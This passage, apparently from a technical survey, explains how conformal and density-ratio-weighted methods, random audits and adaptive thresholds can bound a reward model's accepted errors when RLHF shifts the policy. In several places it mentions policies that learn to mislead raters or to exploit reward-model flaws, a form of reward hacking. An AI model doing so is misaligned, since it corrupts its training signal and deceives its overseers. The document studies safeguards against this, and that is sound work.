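Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization. They add a chi-squared penalty, because the chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy. With both penalties, the largest density ratio is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For rewards between 0 and 5 and β = 0.1, that is about 51, compared with 5 × 10^21 under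 the KL penalty alone. The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so the exact figures matter less than how the cap on the ratio grows, which is in proportion to 1/β with both penalties and exponentially in 1/β with the KL penalty alone.

Their main theorem concerns the quality of the trained policy, and they did not study escalation. If the density ratio is capped at 51, a joint error rate of 1 percent could still rise to 51 percent. A chi-squared penalty would therefore make a density-ratio limit usable for an escalation rule when the original error rate is very low, but it would not keep the rule's threshold valid.

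Density ratios can also be very large when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a group of strange responses has a total probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and training raises it to 1 percent. The responses become 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. If the reward model overrates them by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10 with almost no penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. With such errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy.

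### The assumptions that training breaks

Training the policy breaks **exchangeability**. The calibration responses come from the reference policy and the new ones from a policy trained towards high rewards, so reordering them would change their joint probability. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a method for training on a language model's judgments, reweights the calibration examples to correct for this shift. It notes that the reward ranges of Pan and colleagues, which give uncertain responses less weight, include no explicit correction.

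A much smaller change than training can break exchangeability. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the questions the same and changed only the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities sharper or flatter, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. They tested eight small language models on a hard multiple-choice exam, with a target of 90 percent set coverage. Set coverage averaged 90.2 percent when calibration and use had the same settings, but 63.9 percent when the settings differed, with a worst case of 50.8 percent.

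Some mismatches did little harm, and others made the prediction sets larger than necessary. The worst failures occurred at low temperatures, which push the probability of a correct but less favoured answer towards zero, so the answer drops out of the set.

The same thing could happen to a reward model if a developer calibrates it and then changes how it runs to save memory or time. Halving the temperature doubles every reward gap, so a threshold of 2 would accept pairs whose gap used to be as small as 1. For the imaginary reward model in the earlier risk–acceptance table, selective risk would rise from 8 to 13 percent. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that a developer can guard against this by calibrating under every possible setting and using the most cautious threshold. A developer can't calibrate on future policies, because their responses don't exist yet.

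A developer can learn about the new policy's responses from the reference policy's only if the reference policy also produces them reasonably often, a condition called overlap. Best-of-n meets this condition because it selects from the reference policy's responses. After training, the new policy may often give a response that the reference policy would have written once in a million attempts. The density ratio for that response is finite, but a calibration set of 499 responses will almost certainly contain nothing like it. If the developer sampled the calibration responses with a setting that excludes unlikely words, some of the new policy's responses may have had no chance of appearing, which would make their density ratio infinite.

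The limits in the table assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of responses changes but the correct judgment of any given response does not. That assumption fails if the rater pool's preferences change. If the policy learns to mislead raters, the limits may still hold for whether raters approve of a response, but not for whether it is true.

Conformal methods set a threshold on one sample and assume that the new cases it is applied to are independent of that sample. RLHF breaks this assumption because the threshold determines which of the reward model's judgments the policy learns from, and the policy then determines which responses the reward model scores next. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift, because the new inputs depend on data already collected.

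*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circular problem in automatic control. A controller uses an imperfect model of a physical system, and a conformal method measures the model's error in trial runs to set a safety margin. The margin changes how the controller behaves, so the measured error no longer applies.

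In their example, a controller must keep an object's position at zero or above, but its model has the control direction backwards. The trial runs used pushes that moved the object away from zero, so every run was safe. The new controller applies the margin by pushing harder near zero, in the direction the model wrongly predicts is safe. This drives the object below zero, where the model's error is at least twice the margin. A larger margin would only make the controller push harder in that direction.

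A cap on the density ratio still limits errors under this kind of feedback. If no response can become more than 16 times as likely, the joint error rate can grow at most 16-fold, whatever data the policy learned from. The original conformal limit may not hold, because a policy trained on the calibration labels themselves could learn to favour exactly the errors that the calibration set missed.

### Selective classifiers under shift

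Experiments on other kinds of classifier show that confidence scores tend to become less reliable when inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot tested three kinds of shift: artificial points that they rotated, stretched or moved, small photographs with increasing amounts of corruption, and tissue images in Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset, from a hospital that had supplied no training data. In each case, the classifiers fell further short of the ideal selective classifier as the shift became more severe. They became confidently wrong, so declining the least confident cases no longer removed most of the errors.

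Rabanser and Papernot bound the damage from a shift by the largest difference between a function's average on the old inputs and its average on the new ones, across all functions in a chosen family. If the family contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this difference is the total variation distance. A smaller family can give a tighter bound, but only if it contains the functions that describe the classifier's errors.

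The new hospital's images differed from the training images for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A policy in training instead shifts towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, so these tests probably understate the problem for reward models. Heng and Soh also describe covariate shift as relatively underexplored in selective classification.

Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, use conformal thresholds when training a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their method samples a few answers to each problem and stops when they agree enough for the conformal set to contain only one. They prove that a shift between the calibration and test distributions lowers set coverage by at most the total variation distance between the two, plus a small term for sample size. To test this, they calibrated the thresholds on GSM8K, which contains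 school mathematics problems, and applied them to harder problems with a target of 88 percent.

| Test problems | Estimated total variation distance | Lowest set coverage the theorem allows | Measured set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Set coverage fell well below the target but stayed above the limit every time. But Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features, such as how often the model solved the problems and how many words they shared with the calibration problems. School arithmetic problems are easy to tell apart from graduate science questions, so the true distance between those two sets must be close to 1, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. The measured drops in coverage are informative,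 but they don't confirm the limit.

The test also changed the problems but kept the policy fixed. The same theorem would apply to a change of policy if the developer knew the distance between the old and new responses. For best-of-16, where that distance is 0.78, the guarantee would fall from a target of 88 percent to about 10 percent.

### When the limit nearly survives

If the policy has barely changed since calibration, its joint error rate can't have grown much. For example, if the rate was 1 percent at calibration and no response has become more than 5 percent likelier, the rate is now at most 1.05 percent. A KL divergence of 0.001 nats would limit it to about 1.5 percent.

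But small updates add up, because the current policy must be compared with the one that supplied the calibration responses. If each update can make a response 5 percent more likely, ten updates can make it 1.6 times as likely and a hundred can make it about 130 times as likely.

Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrate every 50 training steps, using fresh answers from the current policy. Set coverage was never more than 0.2 percentage points below its target, but they measured it at the recalibration points, so this result doesn't test a threshold that is 50 steps old. Recalibrating every 25 steps gave no measurable gain in the policy's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about how well an older threshold holds. Their method also relies on an automatic checker for the correct answers, whereas a reward model's developer would have to pay people for new labels each time.

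Even a large shift does little harm if the reward model's errors are unrelated to its rewards. The table shows how best-of-16 changes a joint error rate of 1 percent, depending on where the errors fall in a ranking of the reference policy's responses by reward.

| Position of the errors in the ranking | Joint error rate under best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| All of the top 1% | 14.9% |
| Evenly across the top 10% | 8.1% |
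| Evenly across all responses | 1.0% |
| Evenly across the bottom half | Less than 0.0001% |

In the last row, the errors are good responses that the reward model confidently rates below the fixed answer. Best-of-16 almost never selects these responses, so the errors rarely appear in the judgments, but the user loses some good responses. Many reward models probably make both kinds of error. If half of the 1 percent are overrated responses at the very top and half are underrated ones near the bottom, best-of-16 raises the joint error rate to 7.7 percent.

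Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large mistakes are extremely rare, loosening the KL penalty can make the best policy as useful as one likes. The reward models they measured were consistent with this condition. But their result is about average usefulness, which can rise together with the error rate. In the best-of-16 example, the 85 percent of selected responses without a flaw may improve enough to make users happier overall, even though the reward model's selective risk is seven times as high as the developer measured.

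An ordinary calibration set of 499 responses includes only about 5 from the top 1 percent by reward, too few to tell which row of the table applies. A developer could instead draw 10,000 responses from the reference policy and have people label the 100 with the highest rewards. In the example, all 100 would be flawed.

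## Can the policy's own probabilities restore a guarantee?

A developer can measure exactly how training has changed the probability of any response, without anyone labeling data. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. The developer can compute this probability under both the new policy and the reference policy, then divide the first by the second to get the response's density ratio.

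Changing a policy causes a shift in responses that is unusually easy to measure, because the developer knows the probability each policy assigns to any response. By contrast, when a hospital buys a new scanner, nobody knows how likely each image was before and after the change. Prinster and colleagues use these known probabilities in conformal policy control, a method for keeping a trained policy within an error limit. The developer can't know how people will judge a new response, but if the prompts still come from the same source, labels on the reference policy's responses can substitute for labels on the new policy's. The method weights each label by its density ratio, which is the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

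### Weighting each label by its density ratio

Ordinary conformal methods assume that the new case is equally likely to take any place among the labelled ones. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that the argument also works when the chances are unequal, provided the developer knows them. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) extended this method, called weighted conformal prediction, to a change of policy.

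Suppose someone shuffles three labelled responses from the reference policy together with one response from the new policy. The four density ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. If the policies were identical, each response would have a 25 percent chance of being the new one. Here the chances are 12.5, 12.5, 25 and 50 percent, because they follow this rule:

chance that a response is the new one = its density ratio / sum of all the density ratios

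Using these chances as weights gives a weighted form of conformal risk control. The developer picks the least strict escalation threshold that satisfies:

(total ratio of accepted errors + ratio of the new response) / (total ratio of all labels + ratio of the new response) ≤ α

As before, the developer assumes the worst about the new response. If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary condition.

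In the earlier best-of-16 example, 1 percent of the reference policy's responses contained a flaw, and the reward model scored them above all others. Among 1,000 labelled responses from the reference policy, about 10 have the flaw, and their density ratios average 14.9, so they make up about 14.9 percent of the total weight. This matches the true joint error rate under best-of-16, and the developer learns it without labelling any best-of-16 responses. Each response's ratio depends on its rank by reward, which the developer can estimate by drawing and scoring more responses to the same prompt.

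Detecting the problem is more useful here than correcting the threshold. The flawed responses have the highest scores, so a stricter threshold escalates the correct judgments first. To bring the joint error rate below 5 percent, the developer would have to escalate more than 95 percent of the judgments, and the reward model would get all the rest wrong.

Under the weighted condition, the developer also has to send some responses to a person whatever their score. With 1,000 labelled responses whose ratios average 1, a new response with a ratio above about 53 would break a 5 percent limit even if the reward model had made no errors on the labelled ones.

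The guarantee requires exact ratios. Taufiq and colleagues show that estimated ratios can lower set coverage by up to half their average absolute error. If the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, the guaranteed set coverage falls from 95 percent to 90 percent.

### What the weights cost in labels

A few heavily weighted labels can dominate an estimate and make it noisy. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give roughly the same precision:

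effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

When the ratios average 1, this equals the number of labels divided by the average squared ratio. Under best-of-n, a response that scores above a share q of the reference policy's responses has a ratio of n × q^(n−1). For responses from the reference policy, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of q^(2n−2) over that range is 1/(2n − 1). The average squared ratio is therefore:

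n² / (2n − 1)

For n = 16 it is 256/31, or about 8.3, so 1,000 labels count as about 121. If the reward model compares two best-of-n responses, the pair's ratio is the product of the two responses' ratios, so the developer has to divide the number of labels by 8.3 twice.

| Selection | What 1,000 labels count as, one new response per judgment | What 1,000 labels count as, two new responses per judgment |
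|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Best-of-4 | 438 | 191 |
| Best-of-16 | 121 | 15 |
| Best-of-64 | 31 | 1 |

These figures can be too favourable when the errors have the largest weights. In the best-of-16 example, the weighted estimate of 14.9 percent has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, the same as if people had labelled only 73 best-of-16 responses. Weighting is worthwhile if the 1,000 labels already exist, or if the developer wants to check a policy before using it. A developer with no labels would do better to label the new policy's responses directly.

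### Policies that learned from the labels

The 2019 method assumes that the new policy doesn't depend on the labelled cases. In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended it to one round of feedback covariate shift.

Suppose a rater approves a response with an invented citation, and the policy learns from that label to invent citations. If this response had instead been the new, unlabelled one, the policy couldn't have learned from it and would have been less likely to write it. The weight has to reflect this:

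weight of a response = its probability under a policy trained on all the other responses / its probability under the reference policy

With 1,000 labels, this could require 1,000 training runs. A developer can avoid them by keeping the calibration labels out of training. The new policy then doesn't depend on which response is treated as the new one, so the weight is again the ordinary density ratio.

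After several rounds, the labelled responses come from several policies, each of which may depend on earlier labels. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in principle handle this and any other joint distribution. They compute the weights from the orders in which the responses could have arrived.

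In a two-round example, a different policy writes one response in each round. The first policy writes response A with probability 40 percent and B with probability 10 percent. The second writes A with probability 20 percent and B with probability 30 percent. The order A then B has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the order B then A has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Given that the two responses were A and B, the chance that B came last is 0.12/0.14, or about 86 percent.

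Ten responses can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and twenty in more than two quintillion. The 2024 paper therefore uses an approximation based on only the last few rounds. In one test, a neural network proposed fluorescent proteins over ten rounds, and a coin toss decided whether each result went into the network's training data or the calibration set. Using the last three or four rounds kept the prediction sets' coverage at the target throughout, while coverage fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction.

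Some of the resulting prediction ranges were infinitely wide because the network had moved too far from its original data. Prinster and colleagues point out that such a range, which rules nothing out, could trigger deferral to an expert. For a reward model, the equivalent is the set {A, B}, which sends the pair to a person. The team also found that limiting how far the network could move kept the ranges finite without losing coverage.

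### Picking a policy by its estimated error rate

Weighted conformal methods certify a policy only if the developer chose it without looking at the calibration labels. In practice, a developer would rather estimate the error rate of many candidates and use the most heavily optimized one that seems safe. This breaks the guarantee, because some candidates will seem safe by luck.

Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a true joint error rate of 6 percent, and each has a 15 percent chance of appearing to meet a 5 percent limit. If these chances were independent, at least one candidate would appear to meet the limit 96 percent of the time. The figure would be lower for real candidates, because they share the same labels and their errors partly coincide. But the estimated error rate of the chosen policy would still be too low on average, even if each candidate's estimate is correct on average.

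The conformal argument also fails if the labels determined which policy wrote the new response. The argument relies on swapping the new response with the labelled ones, and in this case a swap can change the policy and therefore the weights.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues deal with this by making the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method needs a reference policy that already meets the limit α, a new policy trained in any way, and labels on responses that neither the training nor the reward model used. It then works as follows:

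1. Choose a cap β, and reduce the new policy's probability for any response whose density ratio exceeds β, until the ratio equals β. Rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one.
2. Weight the labels for this clipped policy and estimate its error rate. Assume that the next response will have the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss.
3. Start with a very small β, which gives nearly the reference policy, and raise it step by step. Stop at the first β whose estimate exceeds α and use the one before it.
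4. To generate a response, draw one from the new policy. Keep it if its ratio is below β, and otherwise keep it with probability β divided by the ratio. If it is rejected, draw again.

Step 4 is rejection sampling, and it produces each response with exactly the same probability as the clipped policy would. When β is small, it is quicker to draw from the reference policy and keep each response with probability min(ratio/β, 1). The procedure leaves the trained policy unchanged, so the developer can change the limit later without retraining.

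### Using it to limit a reward model's errors

Prinster and colleagues studied unsafe or unusable outputs and did not test reward models that escalate. Applying their method to escalation is an inference from the conditions of their theorem, which allows any loss between zero and a fixed maximum. A developer can therefore fix the escalation threshold and count each accepted error as 1 and everything else as 0, so that the average loss is the joint error rate. The threshold should come from a separate set of labels, because tuning it and β on the same labels would bring back the selection problem.

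In the best-of-16 example, the density ratios have the same distribution for every prompt, so each label's weight is simply its ratio or β, whichever is smaller. The condition becomes:

(total clipped ratio of accepted errors + β) / (total clipped ratio of all labels + β) ≤ α

Suppose β = 1 and 10 of the 1,000 labelled responses have the flaw. Each flawed response counts as 1, but all 1,000 together count as only about 221, because most have ratios close to zero under best-of-16. Adding 1 to both totals gives an estimate of 11/222, just under the 5 percent limit.

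| Cap β | Highest ratio after rescaling | True joint error rate | Estimate from the labels | Within 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.9% | 4.3% | Yes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5% | 5.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.4% | 6.0% | No |
| No clipping | 16 | 14.9% | 16.2% | No |

The clipped policy with β = 1 still gets most of the benefit of selection. By the reward model's ranking, its average response is at the 88th percentile of the reference policy's responses, compared with the 94th for best-of-16. A developer could also lower the error rate by switching to best-of-5, but the average best-of-5 response is only at the 83rd percentile, and the joint error rate is 4.9 percent. Clipping does better because it spreads the probability over many good responses instead of concentrating it at the very top, where the flawed ones are.

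With the clipped policy, the reward model still handles nearly all judgments itself, whereas a stricter threshold would have sent almost all of them to people. Restricting the policy is therefore the better way to deal with confident errors. When the errors have low confidence, a stricter threshold removes them without restricting the policy.

A small change to the loss would limit selective risk instead. The developer counts an accepted error as 1, an accepted correct judgment as 0 and an escalated judgment as α. If the average loss is at most α, the joint error rate is at most α times the acceptance rate, so the selective risk is at most α. Ordinary conformal risk control can't use this loss, because a stricter threshold might raise it. In conformal policy control, the threshold stays fixed and only the policy changes, so the loss meets the theorem's conditions.

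### The stability term

The theorem allows the error rate to exceed α by an amount that depends on how much one label can change the chosen cap. For a loss between 0 and 1, it states:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

Here ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If α is 5 percent and ε is 1 percent, the limit rises from 5 to just under 6 percent.

A few influential errors can make ε larger. With 10 flawed responses among the 1,000 labels, the largest cap that passes is about 1.03; with 9, it is about 1.5. Most replacements involve only sound responses and barely move the cap. A rough calculation puts ε between 2 and 4 percent, so the theorem would guarantee only an average joint error rate of at most 7 to 9 percent.

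The real average in this example is close to 5 percent, so the theorem's bound is loose. But the error rate varies widely between calibration sets. About 13 percent of them would contain 6 or fewer flawed responses, and the developer would then choose a cap that gives a joint error rate of 7 percent or more. The guarantee is marginal, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Experiments with controlled policies

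The experiment most like RLHF used a small language model with 14 million parameters to write sequences of 32 tokens. An artificial test modelled on protein design scored each sequence and marked some as infeasible, much as a laboratory can't produce every protein. In each round, Prinster and colleagues sampled sequences, scored them and trained the model on the results with direct preference optimization. Without control, more than 80 percent of the sequences were soon infeasible. Control kept that share near the chosen limit, and the scores still improved.

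Moderate control also produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But the limits used for moderate control allowed more than 60 percent of the sequences to be infeasible. A 5 percent limit for a reward model would require much tighter control of the policy, and these results don't show how much improvement would remain.

In a second experiment, a model chose which data points to learn from next, with a limit of 20 percent on infeasible choices. The method met the limit on three datasets, and the model was sometimes more accurate than without control. The researchers constructed the constraints themselves because the datasets had none. In a third experiment, on a two-dimensional optimization problem, a standard method exceeded a 40 percent limit at all three settings tested but stayed below it with conformal control.

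An automatic rule labeled each output as feasible or infeasible, so the labels were consistent and easy to produce. The sequences were also much shorter than a chatbot's answers.

### A limit for nearly every calibration set

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, that the chosen policy's error rate stays below the limit in each round for all but a small share δ of possible histories. They also address a weakness in conformal policy control. Its theorem requires exact weights over all possible orders, but after the first round its practical version treats past data as independent draws from a mixture of past policies. Nobody has shown how close this approximation comes to the exact weights.

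Guo and colleagues approximate the weights with Sinkhorn scaling, a method from the 1960s. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives each response, with one row per policy and one column per response. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until every row and column sums to one. The last row then gives each response's approximate chance of being the newest.

For the two-round example with responses A and B, the approximation gives B a 71 percent chance of having come last, while the exact figure is 86 percent. The approximation improves with more data. If all the labels come from one policy, Sinkhorn scaling is nearly exact as long as every density ratio is small compared with the number of labels. It gives larger ratios too little weight, which is worrying for a reward model because the policy has learned to favour the responses with the largest ratios. Guo and colleagues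 found the approximation error to be small in their own tests.

To choose a policy, they add a safety margin to every candidate's estimated error rate:

1. Multiply each label's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a bell curve, and add up the results for each candidate.
2. Record the largest total among the candidates.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the value that the largest total exceeds in only a share δ of the repetitions. This is the margin.
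4. Keep the candidates whose estimate plus margin is below α. If none qualifies, use a policy already known to be safe.

The margin covers the worst underestimate among all the candidates, so the developer can pick any survivor, including the one with the highest reward, without the bias that comes from choosing a policy after estimating its error rate. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. It also requires a fixed, finite list of candidates and a minimum probability for every possible action. That minimum could be 1 percent when the actions are a handful of medical diagnoses, but for all the answers a chatbot might write, it would be so close to zero that the condition gives no practical assurance.

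The test most relevant to escalation used SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. A language model could refuse to answer, which took the place of escalation. The method had to keep the selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, to at most 10 percent in at least 80 percent of 200 calibration histories. Guo and colleagues report that it did so as the model changed. But they fixed the series of model versions in advance, so no version had learned from the calibration labels, and the experiment tested the method under a large shift but not under feedback.

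They also tested the margin on medical answers, where the method had to remove false claims and the data distribution did not shift. Over 1,000 random splits, the method with the margin met the limit as often as promised. The method of Prinster and colleagues did not, as expected, because its guarantee holds only on average. An older high-probability method also met the limit but removed more of the true claims.

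### Long responses

The density ratio of a response is the product of its tokens' density ratios, so small changes to each token compound. If training makes each token of a 300-token answer 5 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 2.3 million times as likely.

The number of labels needed grows just as quickly. If the log density ratio is normally distributed, the effective sample size is the number of labels times e^(−2 × KL divergence). At a divergence of 1 nat for the whole response, 1,000 labels count as 135. At 2 nats they count as 18, and at 5 nats as less than one. The 300-token answer has a divergence of about 15 nats, at which no realistic number of labels would help. Weighting old labels is practical for best-of-n with a modest n, for short outputs and for policies that have barely changed.

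Clipping doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose nearly all of the new policy's probability lies on answers that are a million times more likely than before. Clipping at β = 5 reduces them all by the same factor, and rescaling then restores almost all the probability they lost. The cap has an effect only when β is low enough to bring back the reference policy's ordinary answers. The search in step 3 accounts for this because its weights include the rescaling, but the policy it finds may be close to the reference policy. Rejection sampling also becomes slow. If the developer has to discard 99.9 percent of the draws, each response takes about a thousand draws.

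### Errors in the weights

With a trained policy, the share of draws that rejection sampling keeps varies by prompt, unlike in the best-of-16 example. Each label's weight must then be its clipped ratio divided by the share for its prompt. The developer can estimate that share by drawing extra responses, which requires computation but no labels.

Even the token probabilities may be slightly wrong, for instance if the software that generates the responses rounds numbers differently from the software that calculates their probabilities. An error of 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, changes the ratio for a 300-token answer by 35 percent. The developer also has to use the probabilities that produced the responses, which reflect any temperature setting or exclusion of unlikely words.

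Density ratios correct only for the change in policy. If the mix of prompts changes too, the weights are wrong by an unknown amount. The mix is easier to keep stable in training than after release, because the developer chooses the training prompts and can draw them and the calibration prompts at random from one pool. A training schedule that moves from easy prompts to hard ones would change the mix.

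### Responses the reference policy almost never writes

Labels can't provide evidence about responses missing from the calibration set. A partial check needs no labels, because the density ratios should average 1 across the reference policy's responses. If 1,000 sampled responses have an average ratio of 0.2, the sample is missing most of what the new policy writes, and the weighted error estimate provides little evidence about those responses.

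Smaller gaps can pass this check. In an earlier example, training raised a group of strange responses from one in a million to 1 percent of the policy's output. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none of them, and the average ratio would be about 0.99, which looks normal. But each strange response has a ratio of 10,000, so the weighted condition will send it to a person if the developer calculates every new response's ratio before accepting the reward model's judgment. Conformal policy control would instead make these responses rare again.

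Some shortcuts remove this protection. Developers often limit very large ratios to make an estimate less noisy, but applying that limit to new responses would let the most unusual ones through. Prinster and colleagues estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of the new policy's responses, and that sample can miss a rare response with a much larger ratio.

If the reference policy could never have written a response, that response's density ratio is infinite and the theorems don't cover it. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the reference policy into the new one to satisfy their overlap condition. This ensures that the new policy can write everything the reference policy can, but the danger for a reward model comes from responses that only the new policy can write. The clipped policy excludes those responses completely, so a developer who wants to keep them has to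 pay people to judge them.

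## What can be promised when the shift is unknown?

Reweighting by density ratios works only if the developer knows how much more likely each response has become, and if the old labels include responses like the new ones. Long answers or a new mix of prompts can break these conditions. Other guarantees need no density ratio, but each requires something else, such as a label for every judgment, a random sample of labels, access to the new responses in advance, or a person who answers whenever an input is unfamiliar. Researchers developed these methods for tasks such as forecasting, answering questions and recognizing letters, so their application to a reward model that escalates judgments to people is inferred from the conditions of their proofs.

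### Adjusting the threshold after every judgment

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to find one threshold that will stay correct. They start with a conformal method and adjust its setting after every prediction:

new setting = old setting + γ × (α − error)

Here α is the target error rate, and γ is a small number that controls how fast the setting changes. For a reward model, "error" is 1 if the model accepted a wrong judgment and 0 otherwise. A lower setting makes the escalation threshold stricter, and if the setting falls below zero, the rule escalates every pair.

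If α is 5 percent and γ is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each accepted error lowers the setting by 0.00475 and every other judgment raises it by 0.00025. It therefore takes 19 judgments without an accepted error to reverse the drop from one error.

The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Once the setting is below zero, the reward model accepts nothing and can make no errors, so the setting rises again. It can therefore never fall below −γ. Conformal prediction sets also keep it from rising far above 1, because the sets are then empty and always miss. Errors push the setting down and everything else pushes it up, so a setting that stays in this range forces the two to balance. After T predictions that start from a setting of α₁, the average error rate differs from α by at most:

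(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

With α₁ = 0.05, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 judgments, this limit is 0.955/50, or about 1.9 percentage points. The limit is tighter on the harmful side, where the average exceeds 5 percent. A setting that starts at 0.05 can fall by at most 0.055, so the excess is at most 0.055/50, or 0.11 points, after 10,000 judgments and 1.1 points after 1,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a target of 90 percent set coverage. A fixed setting missed the target badly on some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive setting stayed close to it over two-year windows. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering the counties by time zone to imitate election night. Set coverage under the fixed setting dropped whenever counties in a new time zone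 began to report, but the adaptive setting kept it near 90 percent.

### Errors in bursts

A long-run average error rate can stay within its limit even if nearly every judgment in some period is wrong. If the reward model makes no accepted errors for 1,800 judgments, the setting rises from 0.05 to 0.50. The model could then accept 106 wrong judgments in a row before the setting fell below zero, provided its confidence in each one cleared the tightening threshold. The error rate over all 1,906 judgments would be 5.6 percent, which is within the limit.

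This pattern is especially dangerous in RLHF. A policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model will tend to keep exploiting it, so the errors may cluster and dominate a single update. Escalating more pairs later brings the average error back down, but it doesn't undo that update.

A larger γ makes the rule react faster. From a setting of 1, the rule would reach full escalation after 211 accepted errors in a row with γ = 0.005, but after only 22 with γ = 0.05. But a larger γ also makes the threshold swing widely even when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès show that, in a simplified model of gradual change, the best γ grows with the square root of the size of the shift, which the developer doesn't know.

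The choice of score affects coverage too. In the stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès also tried a score that didn't adjust for how volatile the market was at the time. With that score, the sets' coverage moved much further above and below 90 percent, although the guarantee on the long-run average still applied.

That guarantee limits the joint error rate, not the selective risk. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the rule could therefore meet a 5 percent limit even though every judgment it accepted was wrong.

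### The errors that escalation hides

The update also requires knowing whether each accepted judgment was wrong. On election night, the true vote total arrives for every county. In an escalation system, people label only the pairs that the reward model hands over, so there are no labels to check the accepted judgments against.

If the developer counted every unlabelled judgment as correct, the setting would keep rising until the reward model accepted everything. The developer can't use the labels from escalated pairs to estimate the error rate on accepted pairs, because the escalated pairs are the ones with low confidence. Suppose the reward model escalates 300 of 1,000 pairs, and people find that it would have been wrong on 100 of those 300. It might be wrong on 7 of the 700 accepted pairs or on 140, and the 300 labels would be the same in both cases.

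### Random audits

The developer can find hidden errors by sending a random sample of accepted judgments to people. If each accepted judgment has a 5 percent chance of an audit, each error found represents an estimated 20 errors among all accepted judgments. Suppose the reward model accepts 10,000 judgments, and people audit about 500 of them and find 15 errors. The estimated total is 15/0.05 = 300 errors, a selective risk of 3 percent, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

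The chance of an audit doesn't have to be the same for every judgment, as long as it is known and never zero. A developer who distrusts the highest rewards might audit each of the 1,000 highest-scoring judgments with a 20 percent chance and each of the other 9,000 with a 2 percent chance. If people find 30 errors in the first group and 3 in the second, dividing each count by its audit chance gives an estimate of 30/0.20 + 3/0.02 = 300 errors, or 3 percent of the 10,000 judgments. Without this correction, 33 errors in about 380 audits would suggest a rate of 8.7 percent.

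*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), uses the same correction for an agent that asks a person for the right action at random times. They prove that the corrected comparison is right on average, even when later inputs depend on earlier events. The proof requires the random choice of when to ask to be independent of whether the agent is right. An annotator who picks suspicious-looking judgments may find more errors, but nobody knows the probability of each pick, so the number of errors found can't be turned into an error rate.

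Audits can also supply the missing outcomes for the adaptive threshold. If each judgment has a 5 percent chance of being audited, the developer counts each error found as 20 and everything else as 0. One such error lowers the setting by about 0.1 when γ = 0.005, so the setting can never fall below −0.1. With this lower limit, the earlier calculation gives an expected joint error rate of at most 5.3 percent over 10,000 judgments. The actual rate will typically differ from its expected value by about 1 percentage point because the audits are a sample.

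This limit holds for any sequence of inputs, including those from a policy that is learning to exploit the reward model, if the policy can't predict which judgments people will audit. It still allows bursts of errors, and it counts only the mistakes that auditors notice. The proof also assumes that each audit result arrives before the next judgment. Gibbs and Candès list outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems, and a training run that uses human labels would usually have both.

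### Learning a threshold from partial feedback

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study the opposite case, in which a language model either answers a question or says "I don't know", and the user gives a thumbs up or down only when it answers. The system therefore never learns whether the answers it withheld were correct. An adversary may choose each question after seeing all the system's earlier decisions, but can't see the random choice the system is about to make.

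The method gives a weight to each of 1,000 possible confidence thresholds. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Pick a threshold at random, in proportion to the weights.
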